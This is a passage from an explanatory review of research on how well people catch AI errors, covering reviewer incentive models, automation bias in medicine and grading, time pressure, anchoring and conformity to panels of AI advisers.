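| Machine's error rate | Smallest bonus per X-ray | Bonuses for 1,000 X-rays | Errors caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £10 | £10,000 | 100 | £100 |
| 1% | £100 | £100,000 | 10 | £10,000 |
| 0.1% | £1,000 | £1,000,000 | 1 | £1,000,000 |

If a missed error costs the hospital £12,000, as in the earlier example, the bonuses are worth paying in the first two rows but not in the third. The reviewer's effort is worth only £1,000 in every row. With the best machine, the hospital therefore wouldn't pay for a careful review, even when that £1,000 of effort would avert a £12,000 loss. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational employer in this position may delay adopting the better AI, prefer a less reliable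 one that keeps people engaged, or do without human review and accept some failures.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show that the result holds for any scheme that pays in proportion to the number of correct answers. The expected payment has to grow at least as fast as 1/*p*, so the cost of keeping people careful grows without limit as the machine's error rate approaches zero. They also prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids this problem entirely.

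The bonus rule affects how soon the cost becomes prohibitive. Suppose the hospital pays a single bonus only if all 1,000 readings are correct. With an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who never looks has a 37% chance of getting it anyway, so a bonus of about £1,600 is enough to make checking worthwhile, compared with £1,000,000 under the simple rule. If the machine improves to one error in 100,000 X-rays, the necessary bonus rises to about £100,000. This rule works properly only if careful reviewers catch every error and the hospital eventually learns of any that were missed. Otherwise, careful reviewers can lose the bonus through bad luck, and careless ones can keep it because their errors are never discovered.

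Fines would be even cheaper. The hospital could pay £1 per X-ray and charge the reviewer £1,000 for each missed error, and a careful reviewer would never pay the charge. Yin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that pay can't fall below zero, which is realistic for most jobs. They instead propose planting known errors and paying reviewers for catching them.

The model leaves out conscience. A doctor who would give £1,000 of their own money to spare a patient a misread X-ray would check a machine with an error rate of 0.1% without any bonus. If the error rate fell to 0.01%, the same doctor would stop checking unless the hospital added £9,000 per X-ray. The decision depends on the error rate the reviewer believes the machine has, which may be wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how this kind of misperception affects workers' effort.

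Knowing where the machine is likely to fail makes a much bigger difference. Suppose the machine's error rate is 1% and the reviewer knows that all 10 errors are among 100 difficult X-rays. The error rate among those 100 is 10%, so a bonus of £10 per X-ray is enough, and the total bonus falls from £100,000 to £1,000. In the discussion summarised in *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls knowing when to let the AI take a task and when to step in "an incredibly powerful skill".

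Employers may have to pay more to motivate careful work even if the AI's accuracy doesn't change. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only a little easier. Suppose careful work costs a worker £10 of effort and always succeeds, while passable work costs £6 and succeeds 80% of the time. An employer who pays only for success must offer at least £20 to motivate careful work, because the extra £4 of effort raises the chance of payment by 20 percentage points. If AI lowers the two costs to £8 and £2, the extra effort becomes £6 and the minimum payment rises to £30. Some employers would then settle for passable work.

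There is some evidence that effort falls in this way. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, people tried less hard when the AI's prediction was confident. A large experiment on checking company data gave less support to the idea that ordinary bonuses restore that effort.

### Missing errors without time pressure

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, along with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from each table. The researchers had chosen the values themselves and planted errors modelled on those of a real system. They scored the last seven tables, four with wrong values and three with right ones.

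Workers caught 82% of errors in which a number was mistyped, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those in which the value came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts. In one table, the value was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of workers accepted it.

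Inattention doesn't easily explain this pattern. A person can read a machine's answer carefully and still have no basis for rejecting it. Workers had no time limit and spent about 55 seconds on a table, whether or not the value was right. They caught most of the errors that careful reading could reveal but missed most of those that required knowledge to detect.

Beck and colleagues also offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no clear effect on accuracy, but this is a weak test of the contracting model because an average worker could expect to gain only about 7.5 pence and the errors were common.

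A little extra work changed workers' answers more than the bonus did. Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others could reject it with a click. Those who had to type rejected fewer values, so they let more wrong ones through but also threw out fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, so the typing mostly changed how readily they rejected values. It would still be a bad design for a job where missed errors are the main danger, because it makes objecting more work than agreeing.

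Workers treated the last seven AI values in much the same way whether the first three had been correct or wrong. This is consistent with the flight-simulator results, because complacency in the simulator took about 20 minutes to appear, and these workers finished all ten tables in about nine minutes on average.

Professionals leave errors uncorrected even when the right answer is easy to work out. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece one piece of student work each, with a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The work came with a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or an AI system. This mark was always wrong because the work deserved either 8 or 2. Teachers then gave their own mark.

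| | Average distance from the right mark, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too low (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Mark too high (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%, when the mark was too low. The label made no clear difference when the mark was too high.

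The label accounts for only a small part of the teachers' errors. Even when they thought a colleague had given the low mark, which was off by three points, their own marks were off by nearly half as much. No group marked the work without seeing a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of this error came from the suggestion.

It also can't measure how well teachers tell correct marks from incorrect ones, because no teacher had the chance to accept a correct mark. But if the teachers had generally been ready to accept whatever an AI suggests, they would have accepted its generous marks more often too. Instead, they deferred to the AI mainly when it was strict.

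### Whether expertise helps

Experience only partly protected radiologists from bad advice in one experiment. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers scored 82% and 46%, which suggests they were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, but they still misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

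Professional training had a different effect in Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), *AI Knows Best?*. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people recruited online judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. They worked through sets of 20 examples, one set without AI and the others with different kinds of help from a system that was right 80% of the time. The table compares the set without AI with the set that showed only the AI's verdict.

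| | Tutors | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on cases the AI gets wrong, without AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Wrong on cases the AI gets wrong, with its verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Wrong on cases the AI gets right, without AI | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Wrong on cases the AI gets right, with its verdict | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Overall accuracy with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |

The tutors rejected more of the AI's wrong verdicts than the lay participants did (34.0% compared with 24.5%), but they also rejected more of its correct ones (20.6% compared with 13.4%). A standard measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime") separates discrimination from response bias:

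d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of correct advice rejected)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A person who rejects right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero. The tutors' d′ is −0.41 + 0.82, or 0.41, and the lay participants' is −0.69 + 1.11, or 0.42. These figures are rough because they come from group averages, but they suggest that the tutors were less willing to accept the AI's advice and no better than the lay participants at recognising its errors.

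That isn't surprising, because the tutors weren't better at the task either. Without AI, they were right 69.6% of the time and the lay participants 71.4%. Their average age was 22, and everyone received the same short training first. We can learn little from the experiment about experts with skills that lay people lack.

When the AI explained its verdict in writing, participants were more likely to accept it, whether it was correct or incorrect. They spent considerably longer on each example, but their accuracy didn't change significantly.

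In the Greek experiment, the effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or rated themselves as good with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but there is no sign that familiarity with technology made teachers better at correcting the AI.

Expertise may matter most when the expert has information the machine doesn't. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, the radiology study discussed earlier, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that giving radiologists such information about a case improved their performance.

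### Distrust as protection

Some of the workers who checked emissions figures had filled in a survey about AI a week earlier. Those with more negative attitudes to AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Attitudes were "the strongest predictor of performance", according to the abstract of the version published in 2026. But these workers also rejected more correct values. Because four of the seven scored values were wrong, workers inclined to reject values had an advantage. Rejecting every value would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for accepting every value.

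In the tutor experiment, the opposite tendency led to higher scores, because the AI was right 80% of the time. If the AI had been wrong four times out of seven, and participants had rejected its right and wrong verdicts at the same rates as before, the tutors would have scored about 53% and the lay participants about 51%, reversing their order. The same degree of scepticism can look like good or bad judgment, depending on how often the AI is wrong.

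If a machine made only 10 errors in 1,000 cases, reviewers with the tutors' rates would catch about 3.4 errors and raise 204 mistaken objections, while reviewers with the lay participants' rates would catch about 2.5 and raise 133. The more sceptical reviewers would therefore catch about one more error but raise 71 more mistaken objections. Whether that is worthwhile again depends on whether an objection triggers a quick second look or overrules the machine.

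People's stated distrust may not affect what they do. The Greek teachers rated the AI as less able, fair and responsible than a colleague, yet they corrected its low marks less than a colleague's. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou says in an interview with Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

Goulas and colleagues think that a strict mark made the AI seem competent, and in their statistical analysis its perceived ability accounts for most of the effect. This explanation is uncertain because the teachers rated the AI's ability only after giving their marks. They also rated it as less able than a colleague, which is odd if they deferred to it for its ability.

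### Raising the stakes

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested whether people check more carefully when mistakes are more serious. The 52 online participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong on 12 of the 40 pictures. For one group, the disease was mild and they could lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. For the other, it was life-threatening and they could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%.

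When advised by the AI, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate. It also accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses, and the difference was small to medium. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected correct ones. Johnson suggests that pressure may have made people doubt their own judgment and defer to the AI.

Johnson looked at cases in which a participant had been right alone and the AI was wrong. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to stick to their correct answer, but this advantage disappeared in the high-stakes group. The estimates in the paper roughly cancel out, which implies that extra time made almost no difference there, although Johnson describes people as deferring more the longer they took.

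The experiment is small, and the attempt to raise the stakes may not have worked. The median rating of the task's importance was the highest possible in both groups. Participants could lose a few pounds, but no real patient could be harmed. Still, these participants spent more time and gained nothing from it, which is a reason not to assume that people who take a decision seriously will catch the machine's mistakes.

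### How real work differs

Machines fail much more often in these experiments than they would in most serious uses. The advice was wrong in 20% of the examples the tutors judged, 30% of the block-creature pictures, 57% of the scored emissions figures and all the student marks. In the mammogram study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed more than twice as many cancers when cancer was rare. If people also miss more machine errors when those errors are rare, experiments with frequent errors overstate how well people will check a system that fails once in 1,000 cases.

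The sessions were also short. Real reviewers may work with the same system for years, alongside other duties, in the conditions that encourage complacency. They may have less time for each case and no list of correct answers like the one the Greek teachers received.

On the other hand, professionals can seek information that participants in an experiment can't. A doctor can ask the patient where it hurts, order another scan or call a colleague, and an analyst can go back to the source of a report. They may also learn from later outcomes which machine answers were wrong, feedback that most of these experiments didn't give. Responsibility for a real patient could motivate people in a way that an invented disease doesn't, although nobody has shown that it makes them better at telling right machine answers from wrong ones.

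An employer can't tell whether its reviewers are checking the machine's answers from how often they object, because a low rate of objections could mean that the machine is excellent or that nobody is reading its answers. To find out how many errors reviewers miss, somebody has to know the right answers independently, as Evans and colleagues did when they added cases of known cancer to a hospital's ordinary work.

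## Catching machine errors under time pressure

People in a hurry catch fewer machine errors. In the clearest experiment, with 485 people solving puzzles, this happened mainly because a time limit made their own reasoning worse. People with a time limit accepted the machine's wrong answers about as often as people without one, who accepted most of them. The evidence on trained professionals is thinner, and it does not rule out another danger, that people in a hurry follow bad advice further.

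Suppose a program recommends the wrong drug dose for 100 patients. Working alone without a deadline, a doctor would choose the right dose for 60 of them. Seeing the program's answer leads the doctor to abandon a third of those correct judgments, so the doctor catches 40 of the errors. Time pressure could lower that number in two ways:

- The doctor's own judgment could get worse. If the doctor alone would now get only 45 doses right, and still abandons a third of them, the doctor catches 30 errors.
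- The doctor could accept wrong advice more often. If the doctor alone would still get 60 doses right, but now abandons half of them, the doctor also catches 30.

The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Hiding the program's answer until the doctor has settled on a dose could let the doctor catch 30 more errors in the second case but only 15 more in the first.

Time pressure could also make each accepted error more harmful, even if people accept the same number of errors. A doctor in a hurry might adopt a machine's dangerously high dose in full, when with more time they might have moved only halfway towards it.

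### Ten seconds to judge a slide

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories use this figure to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If the estimate is too high, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

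Participants judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images had a time limit of ten seconds each. The AI system was real, and it was very accurate on about half of the images and much less accurate on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues counted overturned judgments using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of DNA sequencing requires. An estimate was correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true figure. Participants made 560 estimates with the AI. In 38 of these, or about 7%, someone who had been right alone ended up on the wrong side along with the AI. In another 29, the AI helped someone correct a mistake. Of the 38 overturned judgments, 19 were among the 280 estimates made under the time limit and 19 were among the 280 made without it.

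| Average error, in percentage points | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| All estimates made alone | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| All estimates made with the AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| The 38 overturned estimates | 19.42 | 27.79 |

The first row suggests that the time limit made unaided judgment slightly worse, but the difference is only just statistically significant, and an analysis of all four conditions together found no clear effect of time. The evidence that hurrying made each accepted error more severe is in the last row, which rests on 19 estimates in each column. The errors varied so widely that a gap this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five, if the estimates were independent. Rosbach and colleagues report these figures descriptively, without a statistical test.

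The finding that time pressure didn't make overturned judgments more frequent is also uncertain. With so few cases, the time limit could easily have raised the true rate by about 4 percentage points, from 7% to 11%. The time limit may also have been too mild. Pathologists usually make this estimate quickly, and in a real laboratory the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting.

The 7% figure is a share of all the estimates made with the AI, including those for which the AI was right, so people must have accepted a larger share of the wrong advice. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who judge the same image twice often give different figures, and an estimate near the 25% line can easily cross it. The experiment had no group that made both estimates without AI, which would have shown how often this happens.

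### How far the machine's estimate pulls

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data for anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. They modelled each participant's final estimate as a weighted combination of their own earlier estimate and the AI's.

| Weight in the final estimate | No time limit | Ten seconds |
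|---|---|---|
| Participant's earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

If the AI's estimate was 10 percentage points higher, the final estimate was about 4.1 points higher without the time limit and 4.8 points higher with it. Poor AI estimates had less influence, but they still had some.

Relying more on the AI when in a hurry can be sensible. Someone combining two independent estimates should weight each in inverse proportion to its squared error. The time limit raised the participants' own average error by 13%, from 13.55 to 15.29, which raises the squared error by about 27%. If the original weights were about right, the AI's weight relative to the participant's should also have risen by 27%, from 0.72 (0.41/0.57) to about 0.92. It rose to 0.96 (0.48/0.50). This rough calculation assumes that the AI's errors were unrelated to the participants', but it suggests that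 participants gave the AI about as much extra weight as the decline in their own judgment justified.

When the AI misjudges an image, the adjustment pulls the final estimate further from the truth. That would explain why accepted errors could become more severe without becoming more frequent. An organisation can't solve this just by telling people in a hurry to trust the AI less, because they would then lose some of its help on the other images.

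More experienced participants relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15). Experienced people could have discounted the AI's good estimates too, so this doesn't show that they were better at recognising its errors.

Participants who relied more on the AI also felt more confident in the estimates they made with it. Average confidence was 3.64 out of 5 with the AI and 3.30 without it. So a supervisor shouldn't assume that a colleague who sounds sure has checked the machine's answer.

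### Puzzles with a thirty-second limit

The puzzle experiment is one of three in Shaw and Nave's 2026 preprint, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. The experiments included 1,372 people in total and studied "cognitive surrender", or uncritically adopting an AI's answer.

Participants solved seven puzzles, each designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

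The first experiment had no time limit. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% of the puzzles it got right and 31.5% of those it got wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. When they consulted it, they adopted 79.8% of its wrong answers. Access also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

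In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had as long as they wanted. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one of the puzzles.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Consulted the chatbot when they could | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Adopted its answer when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Adopted its answer when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |

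The time limit lowered unaided accuracy by about 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often people adopted wrong answers. Among those who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on the puzzles it got wrong fell from 20.4% to 12.1%.

Some popular accounts say that the time limit sharply increased surrender, while the abstract of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* says only that time pressure didn't eliminate the pattern. The stronger claim probably comes from the paper's pooled analysis, across the three experiments, of what people did after consulting the chatbot and getting a wrong answer. The figures in the table marked "about" follow from the changes that Shaw and Nave report.

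| After a wrong answer from the chatbot | Ordinary conditions | 30-second limit | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted it | about 76% | 80% | 58% |
| Rejected it and solved the puzzle | about 18% | 6% | 37% |
| Rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong | about 6% | 14% | about 5% |

Under the time limit, people corrected the chatbot about a third as often. Most of the difference came from people who rejected its answer but failed to find the right one. The share who adopted the wrong answer rose by only about 4 percentage points in this analysis. In the second experiment's figures, it fell by about 2 percentage points.

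Shaw and Nave also estimate that the time limit roughly tripled the odds of surrender compared with a correct override. That ratio rises when correct overrides become rarer, even if surrender stays the same. Plausible values for the estimate range from almost no change to a tenfold increase. The abstract's cautious wording is therefore right, and the popular version overstates the result.

### Raising a doubt or finding the answer

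These results suggest that time pressure impairs reviewers less when they only have to raise a doubt than when they also have to find the right answer. In the pooled figures, people rejected about 24% of the chatbot's wrong answers under ordinary conditions and 20% under the time limit. If every rejection led to a reliable further check, the time limit would therefore reduce the number of errors caught only slightly, compared with a reduction of about two-thirds if people had to correct the errors themselves.

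However, the doubts may also become less informative. In the second experiment, the share of right answers that people rejected rose from 19.7% to 32.6% under the time limit. Calculated from the group averages, d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, fell from about 0.2 to slightly below zero, so people in a hurry were no more likely to reject wrong answers than right ones.

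If people rejected answers at these rates while checking a machine that makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, those with unlimited time would raise about 198 objections and be right in 2.5 of them. Those with a time limit would raise about 325 and be right in 2.8. With the time limit, the further check would have to handle about 127 more objections for only 0.3 more correct ones.

This drop in discrimination could be due to chance. Some apparent rejections may also have come from people who ran out of time, since Shaw and Nave counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer. A reviewer who only has to press a button marked "check this" might do better than these participants, who had to type a solution.

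### A bonus and immediate feedback

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also rejected fewer of its right answers, 7.8% compared with 12.4%. Calculated as before, d′ was about 1.2 with the incentives and feedback and about 0.3 without them.

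Participants became better at telling correct machine advice from incorrect advice, not just more sceptical of all of it. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement. The small bonus in the emissions study had no clear effect, which is weak evidence that the feedback did.

Feedback may have worked so well because the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Participants could learn that it was unreliable within a few puzzles, whereas someone checking a machine that fails once in 1,000 cases would almost never be told that it was wrong. None of the three experiments combined a time limit with feedback, so they don't show whether people can use what they have learned when they have only 30 seconds. Even with the bonus and feedback, participants adopted more than half of the wrong answers.

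### Emergency staff who decide early

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 doctors and other medical staff from six American health systems on 12 simulated cases of injured children. Participants listened to a roughly 90-second report on each case and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or treatment by a neurosurgeon.

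They had no AI help in three cases. In three others, a simulated AI display organised the patient's information as it came in. In the remaining six, the display also recommended for or against each treatment once the report had ended, and a quarter of these recommendations were wrong.

The researchers had chosen borderline cases, and without help, participants made the right decision only about 55% of the time. The recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of 1.8, even though some were wrong. The display without recommendations had no clear effect.

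All participants worked under a time limit, so the experiment can't show how the limit affected their decisions. But many decided too early for the AI to have much influence. In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, participants had answered and moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared.

Those who had already answered but were still on the case when the recommendation appeared rarely changed their minds:

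- In 31 decisions, a participant had the right answer before seeing a wrong recommendation. Only 2 of these answers changed.
- In 66 decisions, a participant had the wrong answer before seeing a correct recommendation. Only 15 of these answers changed.
- In 12 decisions, a participant saw a wrong recommendation before giving any answer. Half of the answers were right and half were wrong.

An early answer seems to protect people from bad advice, but it also keeps them from benefiting from good advice. The comparison is imperfect because participants chose when to answer and may have answered earlier in cases they found easier. In about half of all decisions, they also gave a first answer on incomplete evidence, before hearing the findings from the child's examination.

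### One false cue and several operators

Adding people doesn't help much if the same cue misleads all of them. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) had 17 volunteers watch a drone's view of a virtual landscape and decide whether objects on the ground were targets. A marker over each object was red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. Participants knew the AI could be wrong and had 2.5 seconds to answer.

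In dim light, when the marker was the wrong colour, the average participant was right only 43.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The participants worked alone, but Baker and colleagues calculated how every possible team of two, four, six or eight of them would have voted. Eight-person teams were right 99.0% of the time when the marker was correct and 42.6% of the time when it was wrong. A majority vote improves on individual judgments only if most voters tend to be right, and the false marker had led most of them to the wrong answer.

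Giving more weight to confident participants raised the teams' accuracy on the misleading cases to 54.4%. A program that predicted the correct answers from recordings of participants' brain activity reached 68.3%, apparently by detecting an early visual response that the false marker hadn't affected. But the best person in each team was right 82.6% of the time on average, so the majority had outvoted someone who could often have corrected it.

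The experiment's analysis covers 11.7 million simulated team decisions, but they all come from the same 17 people. The published accuracy figures imply that the marker was wrong for only about two dozen of the objects in dim light. Nobody did the task without a time limit, so the experiment doesn't show how much the 2.5-second limit affected the results.

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* compares a fast AI with a slower, more accurate one in the same drone task. The participants' number, average age and sex ratio match those in the earlier paper, so they are probably the same people. When the fast AI was wrong, individuals were right 50.2% of the time and eight-person teams 74.2%. When the slower AI was wrong, the figures were 61.1% and 100%. (These teams gave more weight to quicker answers, so the results aren't directly comparable with the simple majority vote.)

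The researchers think the delay gave people time to form their own impression before the false cue appeared. That is plausible, but the two AIs also differed in accuracy. They may have made mistakes on different objects, some easier for people to identify than others. The slower AI also presumably made fewer mistakes, so the perfect team score would rest on fewer cases.

### Which judgment should come first

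If a short delay helps, it might seem best for people in a hurry to judge before they see any advice. Three earlier experiments, which Mastrianni and colleagues summarise, appear to conflict on this:

- Rastogi and colleagues (2022) showed people an AI's prediction at the start of a task. People with more time were more likely to move far enough away from a wrong prediction.
- Cao and colleagues (2023) showed people an AI's recommendation after they had made their own decision. People with more time were more likely to abandon that decision and accept the AI's.
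- Swaroop and colleagues (2024) compared the two orders. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster, with about the same accuracy.

More time made people rely less on the AI in the first experiment and more on it in the second. Both results make sense if people in a hurry stick to whichever answer came first, the AI's in the first experiment and their own in the second, because they don't have time to reconsider it. The emergency staff similarly kept most of the answers they had given before a recommendation appeared.

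This pattern may not hold for every task. Participants in the three earlier experiments weren't experts, and their tasks included counting objects, predicting students' results and choosing medicines. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study of price judgments in which time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring, and another in which people relied less on automation in time-critical situations.

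Swaroop's result supports showing the advice first if the aim is to save time without lowering average accuracy. But two groups can be equally accurate and make different errors. If the person is there to catch rare, serious machine errors, a group that rejects more of the machine's advice, good and bad, could be more useful than one that follows it.

To catch machine errors under time pressure, people should usually make their own judgement before seeing the machine's advice. They will also tend to keep their own mistakes, so it is risky to let the same person settle a disagreement with the machine a few seconds later. Where there is time, the disagreement should lead to a further check. When the decision must be made within seconds, a further check may be impossible unless the organisation can choose a safe temporary action, such as holding fire. Without one, the organisation has to decide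 in advance whose answer prevails.

### What remains untested

None of these studies tests trained teams who have seconds to decide, face real consequences and work with a machine that rarely fails.

| Study | People | Time to decide | How often the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology staff, working alone | 10 seconds | Large errors on about half of the images |
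| Shaw and Nave, second experiment | 485 volunteers, working alone | 30 seconds | About half of the puzzles |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | 35 medical staff, working alone | About 2 minutes, including the report | A quarter of the recommendations |
| Baker and colleagues | 17 volunteers, combined into teams afterwards | 2.5 seconds | Roughly 15% of the objects, judging by the accuracy figures |

Rare machine errors could be even harder to catch under time pressure. People searching for rare targets learn to give up early, and a deadline might make them give up even sooner. Johnson's participants took longer over each diagnosis when the stakes were higher, which people with only a few seconds can't do. Long experience with a reliable machine could also make its answer more tempting to accept when there is no time to check it.

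Training and teamwork, by contrast, could make machine errors easier to catch. An experienced crew might recognise at a glance that a machine's answer makes no sense. Members of the simulated drone teams couldn't talk to each other, whereas a member of a real team who notices something wrong can say so before the others commit themselves. A majority vote calculated afterwards doesn't show whether the others would listen.

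An experiment that combined all these conditions would be difficult to run. At ten seconds per decision and one machine error in 1,000 decisions, a crew would work for nearly three hours, on average, to see one error. Observing 100 errors would take about 280 hours. Researchers could plant extra errors to save time, but the errors would then no longer be rare. Real stakes are even harder to arrange, because researchers cannot ethically let a machine's mistake harm a patient to see whether the staff catch it.

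## What makes machine advice hard to contradict

People accept a lot of wrong advice even when they have plenty of time. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, participants without a deadline adopted about three-quarters of the chatbot's wrong answers. Many of these participants may never have formed a view of their own, but people also give up correct answers they have already reached.

Suppose a doctor sees a fracture on an X-ray and then learns that a program found none. The doctor might give way for several reasons:

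- The program's reasons are convincing. It marks the line that the doctor noticed as a normal groove for a blood vessel, and the doctor looks again and agrees.
- The program has a reputation for accuracy, having been right about 99% of earlier X-rays.
- The program is in the majority, because two other programs also found no fracture.

A doctor can check a program's reasons for its reading against the X-ray itself. The program's reputation is the same for every X-ray, so it can't help the doctor pick out the ones the program misreads. Agreement from other programs is good evidence only if the programs tend to fail on different cases, and similar AI systems often fail on the same ones.

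Deferring to a machine's reputation is often sensible. The X-ray reader in the earlier example was right in at most 1 in 12 disagreements with the machine. But a reader who always defers catches none of the machine's errors.

People also defer to machines that have no track record. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which participants identified people in a simulation as enemy fighters or civilians and decided whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its responses contained no information about who the people were. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, which made them considerably less accurate. The robot's physical presence made no difference, as participants deferred just as much when it appeared on a screen. They were unsure of what they had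 seen, so they had some reason to listen to a second opinion.

### Advice from one, three or five AIs

Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which a person assumes that the majority is more likely to be right, from normative conformity, in which a person goes along to avoid the social consequences of standing alone. In Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiment, people answered an easy visual question after everyone else in the group had given the same wrong answer. They conformed in 37% of trials on average. An AI system can't think less of someone who disagrees with it, so one might expect only informational conformity to machines.

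Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 260 online workers. Each worker made 50 predictions of one kind:

- whether an American in 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year
- whether a criminal defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years
- whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again.

Workers gave their own answer, then saw predictions from one, three or five AIs, one after another, each with a short written explanation, and could then change their answer. Each AI was a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by applying a series of tests, and each was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%). The workers' first answers were right about 64% of the time.

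Three AI advisers were slightly better than one on the income and dating tasks. On the income task, workers with three AIs ended up 73.7% accurate, compared with 70.6% for those with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. Three AIs made no clear difference on the reoffending task, and five were not clearly better than one on any task.

The number of AIs also had no clear effect on how often workers kept a correct answer when most of the AIs were wrong. Whether the AIs agreed with each other mattered much more.

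| Correct first answers kept when the AI majority was wrong | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three AIs, unanimous | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Three AIs, one dissenting | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Five AIs, unanimous | 20% | 58% | 44% |
| Five AIs, one dissenting | 51% | 50% | 62% |
| Five AIs, two dissenting | 68% | 84% | 67% |

On the income task, when the panel was unanimous and wrong, workers gave up about four out of five of their correct answers. They kept their answers more often when predicting reoffending, possibly because the researchers had reminded them that such predictions have serious consequences. One worker commented, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility."

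Few workers said they felt pressured. Their average ratings of how pushy the AI was fell between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, regardless of the number of AIs. Some comments do describe normative conformity, such as "When the AI panels formed a majority, I felt I had to go along." Others describe treating the majority as evidence or counting votes.

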